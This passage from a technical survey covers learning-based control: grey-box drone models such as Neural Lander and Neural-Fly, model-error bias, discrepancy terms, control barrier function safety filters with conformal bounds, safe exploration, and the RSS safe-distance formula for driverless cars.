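Suppose the actuator in the one-state example cannot apply an input larger than 3 in magnitude. Random inputs of variance 1 exceed that limit about once in 370 samples, so the recorded data look almost perfectly linear, and the estimate of $b$ is very close to 1. But the uncontrolled state grows by 2.4% per step, so beyond a value of about 125 it grows by more than 3 per step, and no controller can bring it back. The linear model nevertheless predicts that $u=-0.042x$ would bring the state back from any value.

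The third step of Coarse-ID control depends less on linearity than the other two. Dean and colleagues note that their robust design uses only the size of the model error relative to the state and input. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the error were nonlinear or changed from one time step to the next, as long as it stayed within its bounds. They regard this as a weakness, because it makes the design more cautious than a linear plant requires. It could be an advantage for a plant that is only roughly linear, but least squares and the bootstrap cannot supply the bounds for such a plant. The bounds would have to come from knowledge of the hardware, such as the actuator's maximum output and the range of states in which the plant will operate.

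## Known physics with a learned correction: drones and grey-box identification

Coarse-ID control estimates every number in the plant's equations. For a drone, that would ignore much of what engineers already know. Newton's laws describe how a rigid body moves under a given force, and the drone's mass is easy to measure. But engineers lack a good description of the air around it. A grey-box model keeps the known physics and estimates only the rest from data, and drones have become a common test of how well this works.

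### The force of the air near the ground

A drone flying close to the ground gets extra lift from its own airflow, so a controller that ignores this effect struggles to land. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, started from the usual equation for a drone with four rotors:

$$m\dot v = mg + Rf_u + f_a$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $v$ the velocity, $g$ gravity, $R$ the drone's orientation and $f_u$ the thrust, modeled simply as proportional to the square of the rotor speeds. The last term, $f_a$, is every other force from the air. People specified the form of every term except $f_a$.

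Shi and colleagues weighed the drone and measured its thrust constant on a test bench. An expert pilot then flew it for 350 seconds, spending 250 of them at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m and the rest on random movements. They subtracted the known terms from the measured acceleration to get the remaining force, $f_a$, at each moment. They then trained a neural network with four hidden layers to predict $f_a$ from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and rotor speeds. In flight, the controller calculates the total force needed, subtracts the predicted $f_a$ and commands the rotors to supply the rest.

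The baseline was a similar controller with $f_a$ set to zero. In landing tests, it ended with a height error of 13 cm, which the network eliminated. The network also cut sideways drift by up to 90%. A linear function used instead of the network also reduced the height error, but not enough to land the drone.

In a harder test, the drone flew an ellipse that was partly over a table, and the extra lift vanished abruptly at the table's edge. The height error fell from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm. Shi and colleagues had to collect new data for this test and train a new network with horizontal position among its inputs, so the result applies only to that table in that location.

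### Why the proof needs a limit on the network's sensitivity

The calculation is circular because the controller needs the predicted air force to choose the rotor speeds, and the network needs the rotor speeds to predict the air force. Shi and colleagues avoid this by using the rotor speeds from the previous step. Each step then multiplies any remaining inconsistency by a factor that depends on how sensitive the network is to rotor speed. A factor of 0.5 halves the inconsistency at every step, but a factor of 1.5 can increase it by half each time until the commands are useless.

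They therefore limit the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input:

$$\|\hat f_a(z)-\hat f_a(z')\|\le L\,\|z-z'\|$$

A network of this kind alternates between multiplying by a matrix and setting negative numbers to zero. The second operation never increases the distance between two inputs, so $L$ is at most the product of the matrices' sizes. During training, a technique called spectral normalisation rescales each of the $n$ matrices to

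$$\bar W=\gamma^{1/n}\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector. The product of the sizes is then $\gamma$, a number the designer picks.

The stability proof uses the same limit. In one dimension, let $s$ be the velocity error plus $\lambda$ times the position error, and let $K$ be the feedback gain. Then

$$m\dot s=-Ks+\big[\hat f_a(u_k)-\hat f_a(u_{k-1})\big]+\varepsilon$$

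The bracket is the effect of using the old rotor speeds, and $\varepsilon$ is the network's prediction error. Shi and colleagues assume that the rotor commands change by at most $\rho|s|$ per step, so the bracket is at most $L\rho|s|$. If $K$ is greater than $L\rho$, feedback outweighs it and $s$ shrinks until only the prediction error matters. The final position error is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_m}{\lambda\,(K-L\rho)}$$

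where $\varepsilon_m$ is the largest prediction error. With invented gains of $\lambda=2$ and $K-L\rho=5$, a prediction error of 1 newton, about 7% of the drone's weight, would allow a position error of 10 cm.

The proof does not derive $\varepsilon_m$. Shi and colleagues assume that it exists, on the grounds that neural networks usually predict well on data similar to their training data. Limiting $L$ restricts how sharply the network's prediction can change between two training points. Bounding the error there also requires knowing how sharply the real force can change, and at the edge of a table it changes very sharply. That knowledge has to come from physics or from more measurements.

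The theorem would also hold without the network, but $\varepsilon_m$ would then be the largest force the air can exert, and the error the theorem permits would be correspondingly larger. So stability comes from Newton's law and the feedback. The network improves accuracy if its errors are smaller than the force it models. Without spectral normalisation, the controller sometimes produced unexpected commands that crashed the drone.

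### Learning the effect of wind

A drone in wind has the additional problem that the force changes with the weather. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the unknown force into two factors:

$$f\approx\phi(x)\,a(w)$$

The network $\phi$ takes the drone's velocity, orientation and rotor commands as inputs and is fixed before the flight. The 12 coefficients in $a$ depend on the wind $w$, and the controller adjusts them 50 times a second. The controller is adaptive, like the ones Rohrs studied, except that the terms it combines are learned from data.

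Training used 12 minutes of flight data, two minutes in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. A drone leans into the wind, so its tilt reveals the wind speed, and the network $\phi$ could have memorised which tilts went with which wind. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind from the output of $\phi$, and penalised $\phi$ when the predictions were accurate.

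They then flew a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in centimetres. The last column is for a wind that varied between 6.1 and 10.9 metres per second.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nonlinear controller | 11.9 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| L1 adaptive controller | 4.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 13.0 |
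| INDI | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network from another drone | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| Neural-Fly | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) estimates the leftover force directly during flight, without a learned model of the air. Neural-Fly beat INDI in every test, but in steady winds its advantage shrank as conditions moved away from the training data. Neural-Fly's error was 38% lower than INDI's at 4.2 metres per second, 32% lower at 8.5 and only 12% lower at 12.1, which is twice the strongest training wind. When the network was trained on a smaller drone, its errors were only 7 to 20% larger than when it was trained on the drone being flown.

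The stability theorem again bounds the final error but does not guarantee that it reaches zero. The bound grows with measurement noise, how fast the wind changes, and the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce. The adjustment law includes leakage, which lets the proof work without persistent excitation but adds a term to the bound.

The theorem assumes that the commanded force acts on the drone immediately. On the real drone, computation and communication took at least 15 milliseconds and often 30, and the drone then had to tilt before its thrust pointed the right way. O'Connell and colleagues also left behaviour near the motors' limits to later research. Omitting delays and actuator limits caused trouble in Rohrs's simulations and on the X-15, and a better model of the wind does not correct either omission.

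### Results from 2026

Some recent designs put more physics into the hand-specified part. Zhang and Geng (2026), in *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments*, calculated the force on each section of the propeller blades, fitted four aerodynamic coefficients, and trained a network on what this blade model left unexplained. They compared this approach with Neural-Fly's learning method in simulation, using training winds of up to 3 metres per second horizontally and 5 vertically. The two methods performed about equally well when the horizontal and vertical wind components were both 4 or both 8 metres per second. When both were 12, the horizontal error was 20 cm with the blade model and 48 cm without it, and the vertical error was 6 cm with it and 31 cm without it.

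The comparison favours the blade model because the simulator computed its "true" rotor forces from a finer version of the same equations. The hand-specified structure was therefore guaranteed to be right, as it would not be for a real drone.

Some evidence comes from hardware too. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) tested one drone flying directly in another's turbulent wake, in simulation and in real flights. The best results needed both a simplified physical model of the wake and a learned correction. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), the drone learns its correction while flying and speeds up as its tracking improves. In simulation, a single update cut the tracking error to about a quarter.

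Another approach limits the size of the network's correction. *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) adds such a correction to a simple controller. In simulation, this cut the error by 44% within the training range and by 48% at a wind speed 30% beyond it. The second figure comes from a single test in constant wind, so it is little evidence of how the controller would perform in gusts.

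### Fewer unknowns, at the price of bias

Fixing part of a model's structure leaves fewer numbers to estimate, which makes the estimates less sensitive to noise. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and variance is the error from fitting a limited, noisy sample. For least squares with $p$ coefficients, $N$ measurements and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance averages $p\sigma^2/N$ over the training points.

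With $N$ measurements, a flexible model with 52 coefficients and no bias has $50\sigma^2/N$ more variance than a physical model with 2 coefficients. The physical model predicts better as long as its squared bias is below that difference, which is $0.1\sigma^2$ for 500 measurements and $0.001\sigma^2$ for 50,000. Physical structure is therefore most valuable when data are scarce, and small mistakes in it matter more as data accumulate.

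*Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses air resistance as a simple example. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so a grey-box model that includes this relationship needs to estimate only one coefficient. A black-box model, which has no built-in physics, has to learn the whole curve from data covering every speed at which the model will be used.

### Three kinds of model on the same flights

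Busetto, Cereda and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark*, compared white-, grey- and black-box models on real flights of a 45-gram drone. They trained the models on about 56,000 samples from three flight paths and tested them on a fourth, but its top speed and steepest tilt were within or close to the range of the training flights. Each model predicted the drone's motion over the next half second from its current state and the rotor speeds during that time. The table averages the errors over that half second.

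| Model | Position (cm) | Velocity (m/s) | Orientation (degrees) | Rotation rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changes | 36 | 0.78 | 9.4 | 0.58 |
| Physics | 4.6 | 0.21 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| Physics plus network | 4.7 | 0.21 | 7.1 | 0.58 |
| Network alone | 8.1 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 0.71 |
| Network with memory | 11.9 | 0.33 | 6.5 | 0.72 |

The physics model with one fitted thrust coefficient predicted position as well as the same model plus a network of 18,500 weights, and much better than either network alone. Small errors in a network's predictions accumulate from step to step, whereas the physical equations keep position, velocity and acceleration consistent with one another.

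The physics model predicted rotation poorly. The standard formula for the rotors' turning force matched the fast part of the measurements but missed a slow part, and including the formula made the predictions worse. Busetto and colleagues therefore removed it and assumed that the drone keeps rotating at its current rate, which is why the first two entries in the last column are identical. The third matches them only after rounding. The learned correction did not fix the problem, and it made the orientation predictions worse than those of the physics alone. Its only inputs were the current state and rotor speeds, which gave no information about a slow effect that builds up over time.

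A learned correction can work much better if the missing force depends only on the current state. In *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026), a simulated drone experienced air drag that the physical model omitted. The correction cut the error in predicted acceleration by about 70% on test flights.

### Outside the training range

Silverbox, a standard benchmark, is an electronic circuit that behaves like a weight on a spring, with a stiffening force that grows with the cube of the displacement. In *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026), a model containing a neural network reproduced the circuit accurately, and most of its remaining error on one test signal occurred when the signal went beyond the training range. Another neural method had similar trouble. A method using polynomials up to the third degree did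 better there, because they can represent the circuit's cubic force exactly. All three count as black-box methods, so that label matters less than whether a method's assumed form happens to match the system.

*Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (2025) finds that a model containing the right mathematical terms keeps working outside the range of the data, but polynomials can also diverge there, so they are not safer in general. The paper replaces the networks' output beyond the data with a straight-line continuation, which is another piece of structure that a person has to choose.

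A model's uncertainty estimate may not reveal the problem. Schoellig and colleagues fitted a model of a wavy road surface to measurements with a gap in the middle. Regression on waves of the right form predicted the surface across the gap accurately, but with the wrong form the prediction could be both inaccurate and overconfident.

### A straight line fitted to a machine with losses

The statisticians Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan published a small example in 2014 that shows what a missing physical effect does to an estimate. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) repeats it. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. Without losses, each unit of effort would yield 0.65 units of work, but losses grow with effort:

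$$y=\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}$$

The modeller leaves out the losses and fits $y=\theta x$, hoping to recover the true value of 0.65. With 31 measurements at evenly spaced efforts from 0.2 to 4 and noise of standard deviation 0.01, least squares gives $\theta\approx0.565$ with a standard error of 0.0008, so the true value is more than 100 standard errors away. With 3,100 measurements the estimate is 0.566 and the standard error is a tenth as large, so the extra data make the modeller more certain while barely moving the estimate closer to 0.65.

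The line also predicts poorly outside the range of the data. At an effort of 10, it predicts about 5.65 units of work, but the machine delivers 4.33.

In 2001 Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan had proposed adding a discrepancy term, an unknown function that represents whatever the physical model leaves out:

$$y=\theta x+\delta(x)+\text{noise}$$

This removes the false certainty but does not identify $\theta$. The data fit perfectly with $\theta=0.65$ and $\delta(4)=-0.43$, and equally well with $\theta=0.5$ and $\delta(4)=+0.17$. Any other value of $\theta$ also fits, given a suitable $\delta$, much as any pair of gains on a certain line gave Rohrs's plant the right steady output. More measurements give a more precise estimate of the sum, but they do not determine how much of it comes from $\theta$ and how much from $\delta$.

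To recover $\theta$, the modeller must already know something about $\delta$. Suppose an engineer knows that losses become negligible relative to effort as effort approaches zero. Then $\delta$ starts out flat, and $\theta$ must equal the curve's slope at the origin, which is 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* reports that the Kennedy–O'Hagan model does well in this example with an informative assumption about $\delta$, but the assumption involves strong conditions on the function's derivatives, which are hard to obtain in practice.

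Even without that knowledge, a discrepancy term can make uncertainty estimates more realistic. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simplified model of blood flow and got biased, overconfident estimates of its two physical parameters. Adding a discrepancy term gave more reasonable uncertainty. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that, with the correction, the uncertainty ranges contained the true values for every simulated patient, though some ranges were wide. Pooling information between patients reduced the uncertainty by about a third for one parameter and nearly half for the other.

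### When the correction hides a fault

A drone's learned correction is a discrepancy term, so it has the same ambiguity. If the thrust coefficient is 20% too high, a network trained on the force the physics model gets wrong will learn to subtract the excess, and the total predicted force will be right wherever there are data. The fault shows only when the drone leaves that range and the network stops compensating correctly.

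In Zhang and Geng's simulation, for example, the fitted drag coefficient was 3.007, while the simulator used 1.8. They judged the fitted model good enough for control and relied on the learned and adaptive corrections to handle the remaining error. They could see the error in the coefficient only because they had built the simulator and knew the true value, which someone fitting a model to a real drone would not know.

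Changing the order of fitting doesn't solve this. *A Hybrid PEM-GP Framework for Uncertainty-Aware System Identification of Quadcopters* (2026) fits the physical model first and then trains a Gaussian process on what remains. This prevents the Gaussian process from fitting effects that the physical model can explain, but the physical coefficients can still absorb effects missing from that model, as $\theta$ did in the estimate of 0.565. Fitting both parts together can leave the division between them undetermined.

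Independent measurement is the most direct check. Shi and colleagues measured thrust on a bench, so the network could not influence the measurement. Testing the physics model without the network also helps. Busetto and colleagues found the fault in their rotation model by plotting its predicted turning forces against measured ones before they added a network.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the residuals, the differences between measurement and fitted model, form a smooth or correlated pattern instead of random scatter. In the machine example, the residuals are mostly positive below an effort of 3 and negative above it, and they reach nine times the size of the noise. An engineer who trains a network on such residuals without first asking what causes the pattern may lose the clearest sign that the physics is incomplete.

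Engineers can also test the physical constants by refitting them on different parts of the data, since their values should not depend on which part is used. The machine's $\theta$ is about 0.63 when fitted only to efforts below 1, and about 0.55 when fitted only to efforts above 3. To test the complete model, engineers can withhold a whole range of conditions, such as the strongest winds, rather than random samples, which come from conditions the network has already learned.

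Passing all these checks shows only that the model predicts well. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of learned drone models, notes that accurate predictions from recorded motor inputs do not establish that a controller using the model will be stable or safe. A controller that acts on the predictions can steer the drone into states the recordings didn't cover.

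## Safety filters that use a model to block unsafe actions

A safety filter separates keeping a system safe from controlling it well. Another controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action. The filter uses a model to predict whether that action would let the system leave a set of safe states, and changes the action only if it would.

In May 2016 a filter of this kind, the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

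The filter doesn't depend on how the other controller works, so engineers can verify the filter once and keep it when they retrain or replace the controller. This is useful if the controller is a neural network too complex to verify directly. But safety then depends on how well the filter's model matches the plant.

### Safe sets and the barrier condition

The designer starts with the states that currently break no rule. For two aircraft in formation, the rule might be to stay at least 30 metres apart. The safe set excludes states that obey the rule but make breaking it unavoidable, such as when a car is speeding towards a wall ten metres away. The set must be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves.

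Let $h(x)$ be a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant exactly when

$$\dot h \ge 0 \quad\text{wherever } h=0$$

Only the boundary matters, since a continuous path has to cross it to get out. A filter that acted only there would have to intervene abruptly, however. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain a condition that applies throughout the set. In its simplest form it is

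$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer picks. The system may approach the boundary, but the permitted speed falls to zero as it gets there. If some available action satisfies the condition in every state, $h$ is a control barrier function. Among the actions that satisfy it, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposed action.

The model enters through $\dot h$, because working out how fast $h$ will change requires knowing how the plant will move.

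### A filter with one wrong number

Take the plant $\dot x = ax+u$, with safety meaning $x\le 1$, so that $h=1-x$. Suppose the engineer models $a$ as 1 and sets $\alpha=1$. The barrier condition becomes

$$u\ \le\ 1-2x$$

The filter allows inputs up to 1 at $x=0$, up to 0 at $x=0.5$, and up to $-1$ at the boundary. If the model is right, an input of $-1$ at the boundary keeps $x$ constant.

If $a$ is really 1.2, the same input gives $\dot x=1.2-1=0.2$, and $x$ leaves the safe set. The filter requires stronger corrections beyond the boundary, and at $x=1.25$ the required input of $-1.5$ is just enough to stop the growth. Ames and colleagues count this tendency to return towards the safe set as a practical advantage of the barrier condition. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a somewhat larger set stays invariant despite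 disturbances. This is good enough if the designer put the limit some way short of the danger, but not if there is a wall at $x=1$. If $a$ is 2 or more, $x$ grows without limit.

A robust filter requires the condition to hold for every plant in an uncertainty set. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) states the general version, in which Nagumo's condition must hold at each boundary point for every disturbance in a given set. Here, suppose the engineer knows that $a$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 1. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the filter must then enforce

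$$u\ \le\ 1-2x-\varepsilon x$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ it allows at most $-1.2$ at the boundary, and $x$ stays below 1 even if $a$ is 1.2.

Allowing for model error restricts what the controller can do. If $a$ is actually 1, a controller that keeps pushing upwards can get $x$ no higher than $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 0.83 for an error bound of 0.2 and 0.5 for a bound of 1, even though every value up to 1 would have been safe. Setting $\alpha=10$ recovers most of the lost range, but it also lets the system approach the limit ten times as fast, so any delay missing from the model does more harm.

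Weak actuators make the problem worse. If $u$ cannot go below $-1$ and $a$ may be 1.2, no allowed input can stop $x$ from growing once it passes 0.83, so the safe set has to end there. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a method for building a smaller inner set of this kind when inputs are limited.

### Learning the barrier from recorded drives

Finding a valid $h$ by hand is difficult for a complicated plant. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to supply $h$ using only recorded data. Their main test was a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It must reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. The recordings came from 1,500 starting points, with random steering commands.

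People specified one function, $\ell(x)$, the distance from the vehicle to the edge of the obstacle. The network learns a barrier $B$ that satisfies

$$B(x_t)=\min\Big\{\ell(x_t),\ \max_{u} B(x_{t+1})\Big\}$$

So $B$ is the smallest clearance the vehicle will have from now on if it steers as well as possible. A negative value means a collision is unavoidable. The recordings contain only one steering command at each moment, so Tayal and colleagues could not calculate the maximum directly. They approximated it by giving more weight to recorded steps that turned out well.

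Training the barrier this way requires no model of the vehicle, but the filter needs one to calculate how steering will change $B$. The researchers therefore fitted a second network to the same recordings. Because they had written the simulator, they could also give the filter the true equations. The vehicle's ordinary controller imitated the recorded driving. The reward was higher when the vehicle stayed closer to its goal, and it stopped accumulating after a collision.

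| Use of the learned dynamics | Safe runs (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 48.92 ± 1.69 | 20.45 ± 1.84 |
| None: true dynamics in the filter | 99.52 ± 0.58 | 55.91 ± 0.39 |
| In the filter only | 98.28 ± 0.54 | 54.93 ± 0.46 |
| In the filter only, model half trained | 97.03 ± 0.45 | 52.44 ± 0.18 |
| In the filter only, model a quarter trained | 96.32 ± 0.73 | 51.91 ± 0.32 |
| In the filter and in training the barrier | 94.64 ± 0.65 | 46.40 ± 0.02 |

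Replacing the true equations with learned ones in the filter raised the share of unsafe runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%. Using learned equations to train the barrier as well raised it to 5.4%, a higher share than when the filter used a model with three times the usual prediction error.

Tayal and colleagues attribute the gap to actions missing from the data. To train a barrier through a model, the model has to predict the effects of steering commands that nobody recorded in a given state. These predictions are extrapolations, but the barrier learns from them as if they were accurate. The equation for $B$ then passes an error in one state's value back to the states that lead to it. The filter, by contrast, uses the model only for the local rate of change at the vehicle's current position.

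This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The random commands covered the whole permitted steering range, so they left fewer actions unfamiliar than recordings of an expert driver do. Also, no run trained the barrier with the true equations, so some of the gap may come from the different training method.

In another test, they added random noise of up to 20% of the steering range to the filter's output, and safety barely changed, at 97.9%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because noise with an average of zero largely cancels out over time, while an error like using 1 in place of 1.2 pushes in the same direction at every step.

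The proof for this method covers one step at a time and assumes an exact barrier and exact derivatives. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees "remain empirical" when both are learned.

### Bounding the error of a model learned from images

A robust filter needs a value for the bound $\varepsilon$, which a neural network does not automatically provide. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) obtains such a bound for a model learned entirely from camera images. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how the list will change after each action. The system plans its own actions instead of correcting another controller's, but like a filter, it depends on a model and a safe set.

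They bound the model's errors with conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer holds back 99 recorded transitions, measures the model's error on each, and sorts the errors by size. The 90th smallest becomes the bound. If the next transition is no different in kind from those 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls within the bound is at least 90%. With $n$ transitions and a permitted failure rate of $\delta$, the bound is the error at position

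$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

This works for any model and any distribution of errors, though a poor model gets a wide bound. For a plan of $T$ steps, Nath and colleagues allow a failure rate of $\delta/T$ at each step, which keeps the chance of any failure during the plan below $\delta$. They then calculate a tube containing every state the errors could lead to, and accept the plan only if the whole tube avoids the unsafe region.

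The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new errors would be just as likely in any other order. A controller can break this condition by moving the plant to states that the recordings don't cover. In the one-variable example, the model's error in $\dot x$ is $0.2x$. If the recordings contain only values of $x$ between 0 and 0.5, no error exceeds 0.1, and conformal prediction will give a bound of at most 0.1. A filter with that bound allows an input of $-1.1$ at $x=1$, where the true error is 0.2, so $x$ grows at a rate of 0.1 and leaves the safe set. A change of lighting or a worn motor could also break exchangeability.

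Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all situations. If 5% of transitions happen near the limit, a 95% bound could fail on all of them.

As precautions, Nath and colleagues collected calibration data from varied starting points and goals, and required each plan to stay within a region containing most of those data. This requirement keeps the planner from going somewhere entirely new, but the planner can still visit the region's riskier parts more often than they appear in the recordings. It is also unclear whether the calibration data were separate from the training data. The main text describes them as held out, but according to an appendix, they came from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the models had already trained on those transitions, their errors on them would be unusually small and the bound too tight.

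The tests used three simulated tasks with 35 starts and goals each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid certain joint angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump. The table gives the percentage of safe runs.

| Method | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 0 | 0 | 54.3 |
| Staying close to expert demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 57.2 |
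| Learned safety filter without conformal bounds | 100 | 0 | 37.1 |
| Constrained planning that ignores model error | 100 | 30.6 | 69.4 |
| Constrained planning with conformal bounds | 100 | 94.3 | 100 |

Allowing for model error clearly helped on the two harder tasks. On the rope task, it lowered the share of runs in which the planner reached its goal to 89%, compared with 100% without any constraint. The 35 runs without a violation show only that the failure rate is probably below about 8%.

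The proved guarantee is weaker than these results. Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure rate at 10% for the arm and the cube but 40% for the rope, so the guaranteed probability for the rope is 60% at best. The guarantee covers a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, whereas the recorded runs lasted up to about 100 steps. The theorem is also about the compressed lists of numbers. Applying it to the real gripper requires a classifier that recognises unsafe lists, and that classifier has its own error rate.

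### Gathering data without leaving the safe set

Data from near the boundary would improve these bounds, but collecting it is dangerous while the model is inaccurate. Two papers from 2025 prove that a learner can explore unknown dynamics safely under certain assumptions.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process to maintain a range of dynamics consistent with the data so far. Before each experiment, the method searches for a plan that obeys the constraints and ends in a known safe set under every dynamics in the range. Under at least one of them, the plan must also visit a state where the model is uncertain, so that the experiment can provide a useful measurement. If the plant doesn't reach that state, the deviation from the prediction is still informative.

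With a probability the user chooses, the method provably keeps the system safe throughout and finishes exploring after a finite number of experiments. In simulations of a racing car and a drone, a version that explored only as far as its task required accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as two simpler strategies.

The range of dynamics extends $\sqrt\beta$ standard deviations either side of the model's prediction, where

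$$\sqrt\beta = B+\sqrt{\text{a term that depends on the data and the permitted failure rate}}$$

Here $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function, which measures how large and wiggly the function is. The user must know $B$ in advance. If $B$ is too small, the range may exclude the true dynamics and the safety proof no longer applies. Measurements cannot show that $B$ is large enough, because a function can fit all of them and still have a sharp bump in between, like the one in Li's adaptive-control example. The theorem also assumes bounded noise, known constraints and a starting region in which the controller can already steer safely between any two states.

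Less smooth functions take more samples to learn. For one standard class of functions, with smoothness $\nu$ and $n$ state variables, Prajapat and colleagues prove that the number of samples any method needs grows at least as fast as $(1/\epsilon)^{2+n/\nu}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss of performance. With six state variables and $\nu=2.5$, halving the tolerance multiplies this lower bound by about 21.

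*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) presents a method for plants with unknown random disturbances, such as a robot in gusty wind. The method can start from just one control known to be safe and one known way to reset the system, then gradually tries others. In place of a model, it assumes that the probabilities of the plant's future states vary smoothly with time, state and control. It also needs bounds on function norms, which the paper calls a "reasonable minimal assumption". A user who is unsure what bound to use can choose a generous one and accept slower exploration, but needs some knowledge of the plant to tell whether a bound is generous.

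In their simulation, a safety requirement made the learned model much less accurate. When each control had to be at least 90% likely to stay safe, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.002 with no safety requirement. Most of the error probably came from controls that the cautious learner never tried, since this type of model predicts a value near zero far from its data. Such errors treat safe controls as unsafe, which is less dangerous than treating unsafe controls as safe.

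Smoothness is itself an assumption about the plant, and it can fail. For example, a drone that flies off the edge of a table loses its extra lift almost at once. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics to future work.

### What people still have to specify

In these experiments, researchers used data to learn the plant's dynamics, the barrier function and even the variables that describe the plant's state, but they defined harm by hand. Tayal and colleagues specified the obstacle's position and radius. Nath and colleagues trained their classifier on images labelled by a hand-written rule, such as "unsafe" for any gripper height above 9 cm. Imitating experts did not remove the need for such rules. The method that stayed close to expert demonstrations broke the limits on the arm and the cube in every run, and the experts had never been asked to respect those limits. For a driverless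 car, someone similarly has to decide what distance from other cars counts as safe.

The limit on model error also needs support from outside the fitted model. Conformal prediction replaces a hand-chosen $\varepsilon$ with the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones, and safe exploration replaces it with a bound on how irregular the plant can be. Both assumptions are easier to supply than a full set of equations, but someone still has to justify them near the boundary, where the filter intervenes and data are likely to be scarcest.

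## Driverless cars: a safe-distance formula and crash statistics

A developer can argue that a driverless car is safe in two main ways. One is to write rules for the car and prove that a car that follows them will not cause a crash. This proof depends on a hand-specified model of how other people drive. The other is to count the cars' crashes and compare the rate per mile with that of human drivers. This method doesn't need such a model, but it takes an enormous number of miles and covers only the kinds of road the cars have already driven on.

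### A formula for the gap to the car in front

The best-known attempt to prove that driverless cars are safe is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model by researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns common-sense rules of the road into mathematics, starting with the rule that a driver must not hit anyone from behind.

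Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes at a rate of up to $b_f$. The car behind takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and in the worst case is still accelerating at $a$ during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$ until it stops. If the rear car starts at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

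or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

Take two cars on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Let the response time be half a second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 6 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min}=15+0.25+80.1-56.3\approx 39\text{ metres}$$

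which the car covers in 1.3 seconds. These values are only illustrative, because RSS leaves the choice to regulators.

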